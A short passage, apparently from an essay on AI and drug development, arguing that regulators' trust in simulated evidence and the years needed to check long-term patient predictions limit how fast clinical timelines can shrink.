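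That is a good reason not to treat ten years as a permanent minimum, but it isn't evidence that the bottlenecks will disappear within a decade. The changes that save the most time, such as accepting a simulation in place of a Phase II trial, require regulators and patients to trust a new kind of evidence. The copies could design such a simulation in days, but its first five-year predictions about patients would still take five years to check.
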